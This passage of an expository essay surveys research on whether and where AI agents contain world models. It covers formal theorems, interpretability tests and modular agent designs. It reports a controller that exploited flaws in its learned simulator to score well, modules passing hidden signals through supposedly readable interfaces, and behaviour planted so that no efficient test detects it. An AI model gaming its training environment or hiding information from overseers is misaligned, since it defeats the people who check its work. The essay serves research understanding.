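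The assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, never changes. The agent sees the state completely and can get from any state to any other. It is goal-conditioned, meaning that its policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent also has a maximum failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. There are no assumptions about the agent's training or internal design.

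The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose some squares of a grid are slippery, and the observer wants to know the probability P that a move to the left from a certain square succeeds. The agent can satisfy the goal in one of two ways:

- move up first, then return to the square ten times, try the move each time, and succeed at most k times;
- move down first, then do the same, but succeed more than k times.

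The agent can't influence the outcome of an attempt, so its best first move depends only on which result is more probable. If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and the chance of more than six is 0.65, so an optimal agent starts by moving down when k = 6. When k = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62, and the agent moves up. The observer raises k by one at a time, sees the agent switch at seven out of ten, and estimates P as 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less probable result if it is at least half as probable as the other. It could switch at six, seven or eight, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

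For an estimate P̂, Richens and colleagues prove the bound

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, increasing the depth n from 101 to 10,001 reduces the bound on the error from 0.068 to 0.0068. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n). Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode accurate probabilities if that rate does not rise on very deep goals. Rare events are an exception, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be large compared with the probability itself, and the agent need not have learned that such events happen at all.

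The policy of a short-sighted agent does not reveal how likely its actions are to work. If the first action must achieve the goal immediately, the agent needs to know only which action is best for each target. If all actions had exactly the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. Its policy is therefore consistent with any value of the probability P from 0 to 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can narrow this range.

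The exemption depends on the agent's goals, not on how far ahead it searches. The main theorem still applies to an S that looks only one move ahead but reaches all kinds of distant targets by using stored routes. The agent that only ever seeks apples is exempt because it accepts no other goals, so its M can go on treating squares with pears as blocked.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement and queried them with goals of different depths. At a depth setting of 50, the mean error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average. However,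 these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment confirms that the procedure can recover such a model, but not that it would work equally well on a network trained without one.

### What the theorem leaves open about location

The policy as a whole determines the recovered model. An agent could consist of a huge table listing the right first move for every goal. The observer would find the switch at seven out of ten and write down 0.7, although no entry in the table is a transition probability. An agent whose M contains the number 0.7 would give the same result, as would one whose knowledge is scattered over S and U. Richens and colleagues say that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. Since a network's activations determine its policy, the information must be somewhere in the activations.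 That gives researchers a reason to look for it there, but doesn't support the claim that the information forms a module.

The procedure also recovers the true environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it. An agent with an accurate M that plans badly may fail the competence test, and the observer will then underestimate what it knows. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure returns the agent's own model if we assume the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. This again requires an assumption about the planner, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann found unavoidable.

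*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random among actions. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent with no knowledge can achieve the either-or goal half the time, whatever P is, by tossing a coin between the two options. The bound is also looser. With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts (depth 101), it is about 0.11 instead of 0.07.

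Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general. The original either-or goals combine a very large number of sequences, one for each order in which successes and failures could occur, but goals with only two sequences are enough. With these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n. The paper also covers environments that the agent sees only in part, where the transition probabilities may be unrecoverable if all states look alike.

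An agent can be competent at new goals and still fail when its environment changes. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with Richens and Everitt's earlier proof that an agent must have learned a causal model if it adapts to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. Suppose two features of the environment change together at each step. The transition probabilities may be the same whichever one influences the other, and an agent can then plan perfectly for any goal without knowing the direction of influence. That direction matters once someone interferes with one of the features. A swap test that only changes the objective would not show whether M contains this causal knowledge.

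### A wrong model that plans perfectly

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. A model that only has to serve one objective can be wrong about everything that objective ignores. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made this idea precise.

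Many planning methods work by repeated value updates. Given a policy π and current estimates v of how good each state is, the update for state s is

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The expectation depends on the model, which supplies the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions v, if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets.

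Suppose the agent at a slippery junction can go left or right. It ends up on an apple, a pear or a bare square, collects the score for that square, and the round ends. The true probabilities and those in the agent's model M are as follows.

| | Apple | Pear | Bare square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, in reality | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Left, according to M | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Right, in reality | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
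| Right, according to M | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

M confuses pears with bare squares. Under the apple objective, the apple square has value 1 and the other two have value 0. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and going right 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. M gives the same values, so the agent goes left, which is optimal. More planning would not reveal the error, because the pear and the bare square have the same value under this objective at every stage of the calculation. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if updating any value function in a set always gives another function in that set, a model equivalent to the true one on that set for all policies yields the same solution.

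Now the engineer installs a U that gives 1 for a pear and 0 for everything else. In reality, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Under M, going left is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and going right is worth 0, so the agent goes left and never finds a pear.

This M contains only ordinary predictions, with no scores or search, so an engineer who inspected it for preferences would find none. M is accurate about apples but wrong about distinctions that never affected the score, and this pattern of errors is the only sign of the old objective.

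More objectives leave less room for such errors. At the junction, each move has three probabilities that add up to 1, so two are free. The apple objective fixes one and the pear objective fixes the other. Grimm and colleagues derive a general bound for environments with N states and A actions when the rewards are already known. If a model agrees with reality for m policies and k value functions, all suitably independent, the set of models that remain possible has dimension at most N(NA − mk). For 10 states and 4 actions, an unconstrained model has 360 free numbers. With 4 policies, the bound is 200 for 5 value functions and 0 for 10, which leaves only the true model. If none of the policies takes a certain action, no number of value functions can determine what the model predicts for it.

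Richens and colleagues reach a compatible result from outside the agent, showing that an agent competent at many goals must also have accurate knowledge of its environment. But that knowledge need not be in M. An agent that had to find both fruits could keep the faulty M and add a rule to S that swaps "pear" and "bare square" whenever it reads M's predictions. It would choose correctly for both goals, and an observer who questioned it would recover the true probabilities. However, an engineer who removed M and attached a new search to it would still get the wrong probabilities.

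Training may favour models like this M when a network has limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues trained small models on the same randomly collected experience, some to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to give correct value updates. They planned with each model and tested the resulting policies in two simple grid games and a pole-balancing task. Training on value updates generally gave better policies, and the advantage was clearest when the models were most restricted. They say MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, uses a version of this principle.

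A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), presents such models' ability to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage. It is a drawback for an engineer who plans to replace the objective later, and avoiding it would use some of M's capacity.

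## When a claim about a network's internal parts can be tested

Researchers have to look at a network's activations to find out where it stores its knowledge. A large network has so many activations that a determined search can find a pattern to fit almost any description. The claim "this component is the world model" is therefore informative only if some possible result would disprove it.

### The floor plan in the vacuum cleaner

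Li and colleagues propose criteria for world models in the narrow sense of representations of the current state of the world. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the camera acts as an observation function α that turns the state of the living room, W, into an image, X. The network's early layers, f₁, turn the image into activations, Z, and its later layers, f₂, turn these into motor commands, Y. M is the robot's position on a floor plan.

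There are two routes from the room to the floor plan. Somebody can measure the robot's position with a tape, which gives a function φ from W to M. Or a researcher can let the camera and the early layers run, then read the position from the activations with a function g. If the activations contain the floor plan, both routes give the same answer for every state w of the room:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

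If the robot is beside the sofa and g places it at the door, the claim fails for that state. Li and colleagues accept approximate agreement, because few networks compute anything perfectly. A network that passes this test may therefore combine a partial world model with rules of thumb, as a network trained on the board game Othello apparently does.

The equation is too easy to satisfy if g can be any function, because a researcher could pick g at random and call its output the model. Li and colleagues therefore require φ and g to come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. g is often linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For φ, they suggest functions that a person can understand, but admit that this class is vague.

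A representation may also follow trivially from the data. Suppose the camera hangs from the ceiling and shows the robot as one bright pixel. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number and summing gives the robot's horizontal position, so a linear function can find it in the raw image. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no function in the same simple class can read it directly from the input. This condition matters for language models' linear representations of geography, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of such facts.

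The task can also make a representation trivial. If the vacuum cleaner has to send its position to its owner's phone, its activations must contain that position. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function can compute it from the output.

Finally, the later layers have to use the model. Let h extract one aspect of the motor commands, such as the direction of travel. The model is causal if some function of M alone predicts that aspect. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron determines the tone but not each character, so this world model is causal but incomplete.

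These criteria can show that a world model is present and in use, but not that it is free of other content, because g picks out the position and ignores everything else in Z. The same activations could also hold a preference for the sofa.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction applies the same idea to several parts at once. A researcher writes an algorithm as a diagram of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and proposes where each variable is in the network. In the strict form that *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out, the researcher divides the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover block that matches none of them. Changing a block must have the same effect in the network as changing the matching variable has in the algorithm.

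Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also serve other purposes. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and then divide up the coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four items, grouped into two pairs. The answer is "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes the variables L, whether the first pair matches, and R, whether the second pair matches, and then compares them.

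To test a proposed location for L, the researcher runs the network on the items A, A, B, C. L is true and R is false, so the answer is "false". The researcher then runs it on D, E, F, F, where L is false, and copies the values of the coordinates assigned to L from this run into the first. In the algorithm, L and R are now both false, so the answer should change to "true". If the network still answers "false", those coordinates don't play the role of L. This exchange is called an interchange intervention, and interchange accuracy is the share of exchanges after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

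If an agent takes its goal as an input, a researcher could copy the coordinates assigned to the objective from a run where the goal is pears into one where it is apples. If those coordinates do hold the objective, the agent should walk to the nearest pear on the second run's map.

Researchers usually train the alignment map by gradient descent to make as many exchanges as possible succeed. How much the result reveals about the network depends on which maps they allow.

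### Any algorithm fits if the map is complex enough

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof covers exchanges of values that arise from actual inputs, the kind that researchers use in practice. It makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
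3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the activations uniquely identify the input. A complex enough map can therefore compute the values that the algorithm's variables would have, write them into the coordinates assigned to those variables, and keep the other information it needs in the leftover coordinates. After an exchange, the inverse map turns the new combination of coordinate values into activations from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

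A network that picks its moves from a table of stored reactions could therefore match the diagram of M, S and U, provided it meets the assumptions. The planning would take place in the alignment map, so the claim that the network contains a planner could never fail a test.

The experiments suggest that such maps can also be trained. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on the four-item task and tried three types of map. Linear maps gave much lower interchange accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that L and R are mainly in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random parameters.

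They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences that name two people, one of whom gives something to the other. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet a non-linear map achieved perfect interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size, so the map must have supplied the skill that those models lacked. The theorem does not cover these cases, since it assumes that the network solves the task.

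In the experiments, interchange accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of map for an algorithm that copies the first item and computes the answer from it. A perfect map may still exist but be hard to learn, and even the non-linear map tested was probably too small. A learned map may also fail on new inputs. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data.

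### Several explanations can pass the same test

With simpler alignment maps, a claim about one location can fail, but more than one such claim may still pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that there can be several valid alignment maps between a given network and algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

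The researchers' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in many ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers asked which logical steps the network used and where in the network they occurred.

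Even a single neuron can be ambiguous. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither of its two inputs is true, 1 when one of them is and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if activations above 0.5 count as true, and "and" if only those above 1.5 do. Both readings are consistent with all four combinations of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent logical readings each. They then took just two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for both algorithms.

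Larger networks had more explanations: the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one, and the researchers doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once each had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions.

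Looking inside a network therefore isn't guaranteed to resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward in behavioural evidence. How much this matters depends on the engineer's purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that one can require only that an explanation predict and control behaviour. If two accounts of where the objective is both let an engineer replace it successfully, an engineer who only wants to retarget the network can use either. But an engineer who wants to show that a module contains no preferences can't ignore an equally good account that places some there.

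### What could justify a simpler map

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but it reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols use clearly non-linear representations.

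Sutter and colleagues see more evidence against linearity, such as language models that place the days of the week on a circle. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since some researchers still count a circle as linear because it can lie in a two-dimensional plane that a linear map can isolate. The lack of known counterexamples in large models is also weaker evidence for linearity if most searches used methods that assume it.

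Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Swapping the supposed variable changes the output as predicted, although the network doesn't normally compute it that way. Restricting maps further, to rotations, reduces this risk but misses real variables in tasks that need a more flexible map.

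Control experiments can give a better reason to trust a map than its form alone. If the same type of map works equally well on an untrained network, its success is little evidence about the trained one. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress during training, while the most complex maps did well from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Another control is to train the map on some content and test it on other content, as they did with the names. For an objective, this would mean fitting the map on some goals and testing it on others.

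*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends further precautions. Each variable should have its own block, and the blocks should not overlap. Tests should penalise a map that leaves out parts of the network with a causal influence. Researchers should also exchange several variables at once, since exchanging one at a time can miss interactions. According to the paper, these precautions reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. The penalty for omissions is especially relevant to misplaced content, which could otherwise go undetected in the leftover block.

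### When training recovers the variables behind the data

A proof that training favours simple representations would also justify simple maps. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) give such a proof for an idealised learner in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* They assume that everything the network observes is an invertible function of hidden variables z. Complicated scramblings of these variables would fit the observations equally well, so the learner needs some other basis for selecting the originals.

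In their theory, this reason is a preference for functions of low degree. Every variable is either 1 or −1, and any function of the variables can be written as a weighted sum of their products. The function's degree is the number of variables in the longest product. The learner minimises the total degree of its representation and of the functions it computes from that representation.

Suppose a fruit lies to the agent's left (z₁ = 1) or right (z₁ = −1), and is an apple (z₂ = 1) or a pear (z₂ = −1). An agent that approaches apples and avoids pears should go left exactly when z₁z₂ = 1. It could represent the fruit's side and type, z₁ and z₂, or the side and the recommended direction, z₁ and z₁z₂. Both representations contain the same information, but the first gives the fruit's type directly, while the second gives the direction to move.

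| Question | Degree using z₁ and z₂ | Degree using z₁ and z₁z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Which side is the fruit on? | 1 | 1 |
| Which fruit is it? | 1 | 2 |
| Which way should the agent go? | 2 | 1 |

The second representation mixes the objective into the world model, since it replaces a fact about the fruit with advice on what to do. If all three questions are equally common, the two representations tie, each with a total degree of 4. If the questions about side and fruit each make up 40% of the tasks, the average degree is 1.2 for the factual representation and 1.4 for the mixed one, so the learner favours the factual one.

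Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of these results. With a single task, a direct solution never has a higher total degree than one that goes through a representation, so forming a world model doesn't reduce the degree. With tasks drawn uniformly from all possible functions, every sufficiently informative representation is equally complex on average. If low-degree tasks get extra weight and the number of tasks grows without limit, the learner recovers every hidden variable, up to their order and sign, and a linear map could then read them.

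The theorem's conditions are demanding. Every combination of hidden variables has to occur in the data, and the learner must actually find the solution with the lowest degree, which gradient descent may not do. For some tasks, the answer must be a hidden variable itself, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this requirement can often be dropped. The functions that are simple in the tasks must also be simple for the network's architecture. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, standard networks fitted polynomials well within the training range but failed outside it. Replacing half of the networks' activation functions with the identity and squaring functions greatly improved the predictions. This shows how much architecture matters, but the experiment tested only the networks' predictions, not whether they recovered hidden variables. The theorem covers only states of the world,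 not the effects of actions.

### Dividing a world model into smaller ones

An engineer may also want to know whether M itself has parts. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) describes world models as transducers, which use an internal memory to turn a sequence of inputs, such as actions, into a sequence of outputs, such as observations and rewards. In the paper's grid example, one transducer tracks the agent's horizontal position, another tracks its vertical position, and a third takes both positions and returns the reward. The two position transducers depend on the agent's actions but not on each other. In general, a transducer can receive the outputs of earlier ones but has no direct access to their memories, so the interface between them is precisely defined.

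Boyd and colleagues also provide a test that a proposed part can fail. Given the part's current memory and all its inputs from now on, its past should provide no further information about its future memory and outputs. The test adds up, over all time steps, any extra information the past provides. They prove that this sum is zero if and only if the proposed inputs, memory and outputs form a transducer.

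Suppose the grid gives a reward only on the second visit to a depot. A reward part without memory fails the test, because knowing about an earlier visit helps to predict the next reward. The part can pass if it has a memory that records that visit.

To divide a large model, the algorithm finds the smallest group of outputs and memory variables that the remaining outputs could drive, splits it off and repeats the search on the rest. If several groups are equally small, the result can depend on which one it splits off first, so this method doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. It also needs the joint probabilities of all the variables, and it handles only systems without feedback. An agent and its environment form a feedback loop, since the agent's observations affect its actions and its actions affect what it observes next. In its current form, the method therefore can't separate a world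 model from a planner that acts on its predictions, though it can separate the rules of movement from the rule that gives the reward. That reward rule belongs to the environment and may differ from the agent's objective.

### The cost of checking everything

Exhaustive searches quickly become impractical as networks grow. The "exclusive or" network has 18 connections, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible circuits. With five neurons in each hidden layer, there are 40 connections and about 10¹² possible circuits. In their experiments with networks of different sizes, Méloux and colleagues therefore searched only for circuits that left out more than 30% of the components.

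They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The connections between two of its layers, with 128 neurons each, have about 10⁴⁹³² subsets, so they could search only the last few small layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Work they cite by Adolfi and colleagues on the computational difficulty of such searches suggests that faster computers alone will not solve the problem.

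In practice, researchers test a proposed alignment on a random sample of exchanges. Sampling is least reliable for content that becomes active only in rare situations. Cryptographic results also show that a model's trainer can in some cases plant behaviour that no efficient test will find.

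## Systems built with separate parts

Engineers who build a system out of modules know where each one is, so they don't need an alignment map to find it. They still have to check what each module has learned, because a label such as "world model" describes what the designers intended. Training may produce a module that does something else and earns the same score.

### Vision, memory and control

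*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) divides an agent into three networks. The vision module V compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, called the code. The memory module M is a recurrent network, which carries some of its activations from one time step to the next. It uses these activations, the current code and the agent's action to compute a probability distribution for the next code. The controller C chooses the action.

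One task was a car-racing game with randomly generated tracks, in which the agent earns reward for covering the track quickly. V has 4,348,547 parameters, M has 422,368 and C has 867. C takes 288 inputs, which are the 32 numbers of the code and the 256 activations that M carries over. It computes each of its three outputs, for steering, acceleration and braking, by multiplying the inputs by fixed weights and adding the results and a constant. Its 867 parameters are therefore 288 × 3 weights and 3 constants.

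Ha and Schmidhuber trained the modules one after another. They recorded 10,000 drives with random actions, trained V so that another network could reconstruct the frames from V's codes, and trained M to predict the next code. They then trained C with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the parameters and favours variants that earn more reward. Only C's training used the reward, so V and M had no chance to learn what the game rewards. This is true of every part of V and M, and we can conclude it without inspecting them.

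The design doesn't separate the planner from the objective. While driving, C converts its inputs directly into an action without comparing alternatives. The evolutionary algorithm did the search during training, and C's 867 parameters are the result. To make the car do something else, an engineer could keep V and M but would have to evolve a new C.

With only V's code as input, C scored 632 ± 251, and a larger controller with an extra layer scored 788 ± 141. With M's activations added, the original small C scored 906 ± 21, above the average of 900 at which the task counts as solved. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the improvement to the information about the future in M's activations, which they say lets the car take sharp corners without planning ahead.

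A replication casts doubt on this explanation. In *Reproducing "World Models"*, Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan (2018) built the same system but left M's parameters at their random starting values. It scored 870 ± 120, compared with 860 ± 120 when M was trained. They suggest that C needs facts such as the car's speed, which a single frame doesn't show, and that even a random recurrent network retains traces of earlier frames. If so, C was using M as a record of the recent past rather than for its predictions. However, neither version reached 906, and their trained M mostly failed to capture long-term effects, so a better predictor might still have helped.

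### A controller that exploited its simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber trained C for a task in the video game Doom, using M in place of the game. The agent has to dodge fireballs for as long as it can, up to 2,100 time steps, and the task counts as solved if it survives for an average of 750. M predicts the next code and whether the agent dies, which is all C needs for practice. They then put the trained C into the real game.

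In early experiments, C found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that C had access to all of M's hidden activations, as if a player could see the game engine's memory, which made it easier to find actions that manipulate M. To counter this, they made M's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature.

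| Temperature | Score inside M | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random actions score 210 ± 108 in the real game, so the controllers trained in the two lowest-temperature simulators had learned nothing useful. Exploitation is only part of the reason. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters don't shoot, whatever the agent does, so the controller gets no practice at dodging.

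The accuracy of a world model therefore depends on what chooses the actions. M learned from random play, while C learned whatever behaviour scored well in M, including behaviour that exploited M's mistakes. An engineer who tests M on ordinary play and then attaches a stronger planner may get worse results than with a weak one, because the stronger planner finds more of M's errors.

Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to need repeated rounds of collecting data with the current agent and training M on that data. In this plan, M also predicts the reward and the agent's own actions. They hoped that M would learn motor skills such as walking, leaving C to learn higher-level ones. M would then contain part of the policy by design, and the argument that M cannot contain anything about the reward would no longer hold.

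### Modules trained only for the final score

Later designs removed some of the boundaries between parts. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Dreamer series of agents merges vision and memory into one jointly trained model. Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, kept Ha and Schmidhuber's three modules for the racing game but dropped their separate training goals. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a population of 200 agents and kept those that drove best, without testing whether a frame could be reconstructed from V's codes or whether M predicted anything.

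After 1,200 generations, the best agent scored 903 ± 72, about the same as the original. When Risi and Stanley left both V and M at random values and evolved only C, the agents did not learn to drive. Tallec and colleagues used a trained V, so the two results suggest that a good V matters more than a good M for this task.

Risi and Stanley then examined what the evolved modules were doing. They froze V and trained a new network to reconstruct frames from its codes. The new network could reproduce different road scenes from the evolved V's codes, but not from those of a random V. But the evolved V's codes also clustered by whether the agent should turn left, turn right or drive straight. Frames that call for the same turn tend to look alike, so this clustering doesn't prove that V encoded which way to steer, though we would expect to see it if V did. M's activations changed most near corners.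 Risi and Stanley take this as a sign that M predicts upcoming turns, although a module that only responds to corners would show the same pattern.

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) made prediction useful for earning reward without training a module directly to predict. At each time step, their agent receives the real observation with probability p. Otherwise it receives a substitute that the module computes from the previous observation and action. The policy gets no signal showing which kind it has received. Training adjusts the module and the policy together to increase reward, and no error term compares the module's output with the real next observation.

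In one task, the agent has to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. Agents still managed this when they saw only one frame in ten. To find out what the module had learned, Freeman and colleagues used it as a simulator, trained new policies inside it and tried them on the real cart. The best of these policies could swing the pole up but balanced it only for a short time, and in one simulator the pole came to rest at a slant. Keeping a nearly upright pole balanced is easy with an occasional look at the real cart, so the original policy did not need an accurate simulation of balancing. When agents saw most frames, the module did not learn the dynamics at all.

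A prediction loss doesn't always give a better simulator. Freeman and colleagues' 120-unit modules could outperform a module of the same size trained explicitly to predict the next observation, but they lost this advantage when the explicitly trained module was made ten times as wide. Grimm and colleagues found a similar pattern with models trained on value updates.

Another of their tasks resembles the grid of apples and pears. The agent moves around a grid, collecting apples and avoiding fires, and sees only the squares near it. When it steps to the right, everything in view should shift one square to the left. In a typical module that applied the same weights to every part of the view, the predictions were reliable for steps down and to the right, but not for steps up or to the left. These predictions were good enough for the agent to do well. But if an engineer attached a new planner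 that needed to evaluate steps to the left, the module would give it unreliable predictions.

### What crosses the interface

Freeman and colleagues also tried a fully connected module, in which every output can depend on every input. Its outputs were supposed to be a predicted view of the grid, but they were impossible to interpret as predictions. They carried something else that the policy had learned to use, and agents with this module scored almost as well as the others. Freeman and colleagues compare the module to a recurrent network whose hidden activations are useful to the policy but unreadable to people.

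This is leakage, and it also occurred in *World Models*, where C received M's raw activations instead of its predictions. This can matter a lot, since the random M in the replication passed on information about past frames without having learned to predict anything.

Designers of concept-bottleneck networks try to make the interface between modules readable. One module outputs values for a set of named concepts, and the next module receives only those values. But the values can carry information that the concept names don't describe. Suppose M outputs the probability that a fruit is a pear, and gives 0.90 when the nearest apple is to the left and 0.91 when it is to the right. A person would read both as "pear", but a controller trained together with M could use the last digit to determine the apple's direction.

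Rounding every report to yes or no would remove that digit, but also M's genuine uncertainty about the fruit. It would still leave room for other messages. Risi and Stanley evolved a version of their racing agent in which each of the 32 numbers in V's code had to be 0 or 1, and it performed about as well as the unrestricted version. That code can carry any of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages.

Freeman and colleagues usually limited the policy instead, keeping it too small to decode complicated signals from the module. Training then favours output that a simple policy can use, which is more likely to resemble a real observation. But the protection depends on that particular policy. If an engineer later attaches a more powerful planner to the same module, the planner may be able to extract information that the small policy could not.

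### Training modules together or one at a time

Training modules together can also keep them from learning at all. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, observes that a network's layout only suggests a role for each module, and joint training does not force a module to fill that role, or only that role. He tested how well two modules learn together in a small game based on the board game RoboRally.

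A robot on a grid must choose five actions in advance, each of which can be going forward, turning left, turning right or waiting. It receives +10 at the goal, −10 in a pit, −1 on a square with a laser and −1 for waiting. The robot can reach 24 states, each defined by its position and the direction it faces, and 25 of the 1,024 possible action sequences reach the goal. The world model predicts the next state and the reward. The action selector holds a probability for each action at each of the five steps.

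In each of 10,000 rounds, the program first improves the selector, using the total reward that the world model predicts. The robot then carries out a plan drawn from the selector's probabilities, and the program updates the world model with what happened. Each module can represent a perfect solution and learned its task easily when trained alone, but the modules succeeded in 47 of 100 runs when trained together. In the other 53, the robot settled on turning, which avoids penalties but never reaches the goal.

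Glasmachers calls this end-to-end learning, although the two modules did not share a final error signal. They failed because the selector needed accurate predictions from the world model in order to learn, and the world model needed the selector to visit enough of the grid. Once the robot was only turning, the world model received no more data about the squares ahead and could not learn that moving forward would be rewarded.

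In a separate experiment, Glasmachers chained identical modules that did share one error signal. Each had 94 parameters and had to copy one of ten symbols through a narrow middle layer. Each added module made training take about ten times as long, and with five modules, eight of ten runs failed to finish within a billion updates. These problems are deliberately artificial, and he leaves open whether networks for real tasks will run into the same limits.

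For the robot, he suggests training the world model on random actions first and the selector afterwards, as Ha and Schmidhuber did. In the racing game, separate training also kept the reward out of V and M, but the robot's world model learns to predict rewards even when trained separately. Random actions also reach only a small part of a large environment. If a skilled policy collects the data instead, the data covers more of the places relevant to that policy's objective and fewer of the others. The world model's accuracy then depends on that objective, even if the model is trained only to predict.

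### MuZero's three networks and its search

MuZero, from the AI company DeepMind, learns a model and plans with it on a much larger scale. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report superhuman play in the three board games and record average scores on 57 Atari video games, all without giving the program the rules. It has three networks:

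- The representation network h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, s = h(o).
- The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns an immediate reward and the next hidden state, (r, s′) = g(s, a).
- The prediction network f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, (p, v) = f(s). The policy gives each action a probability.

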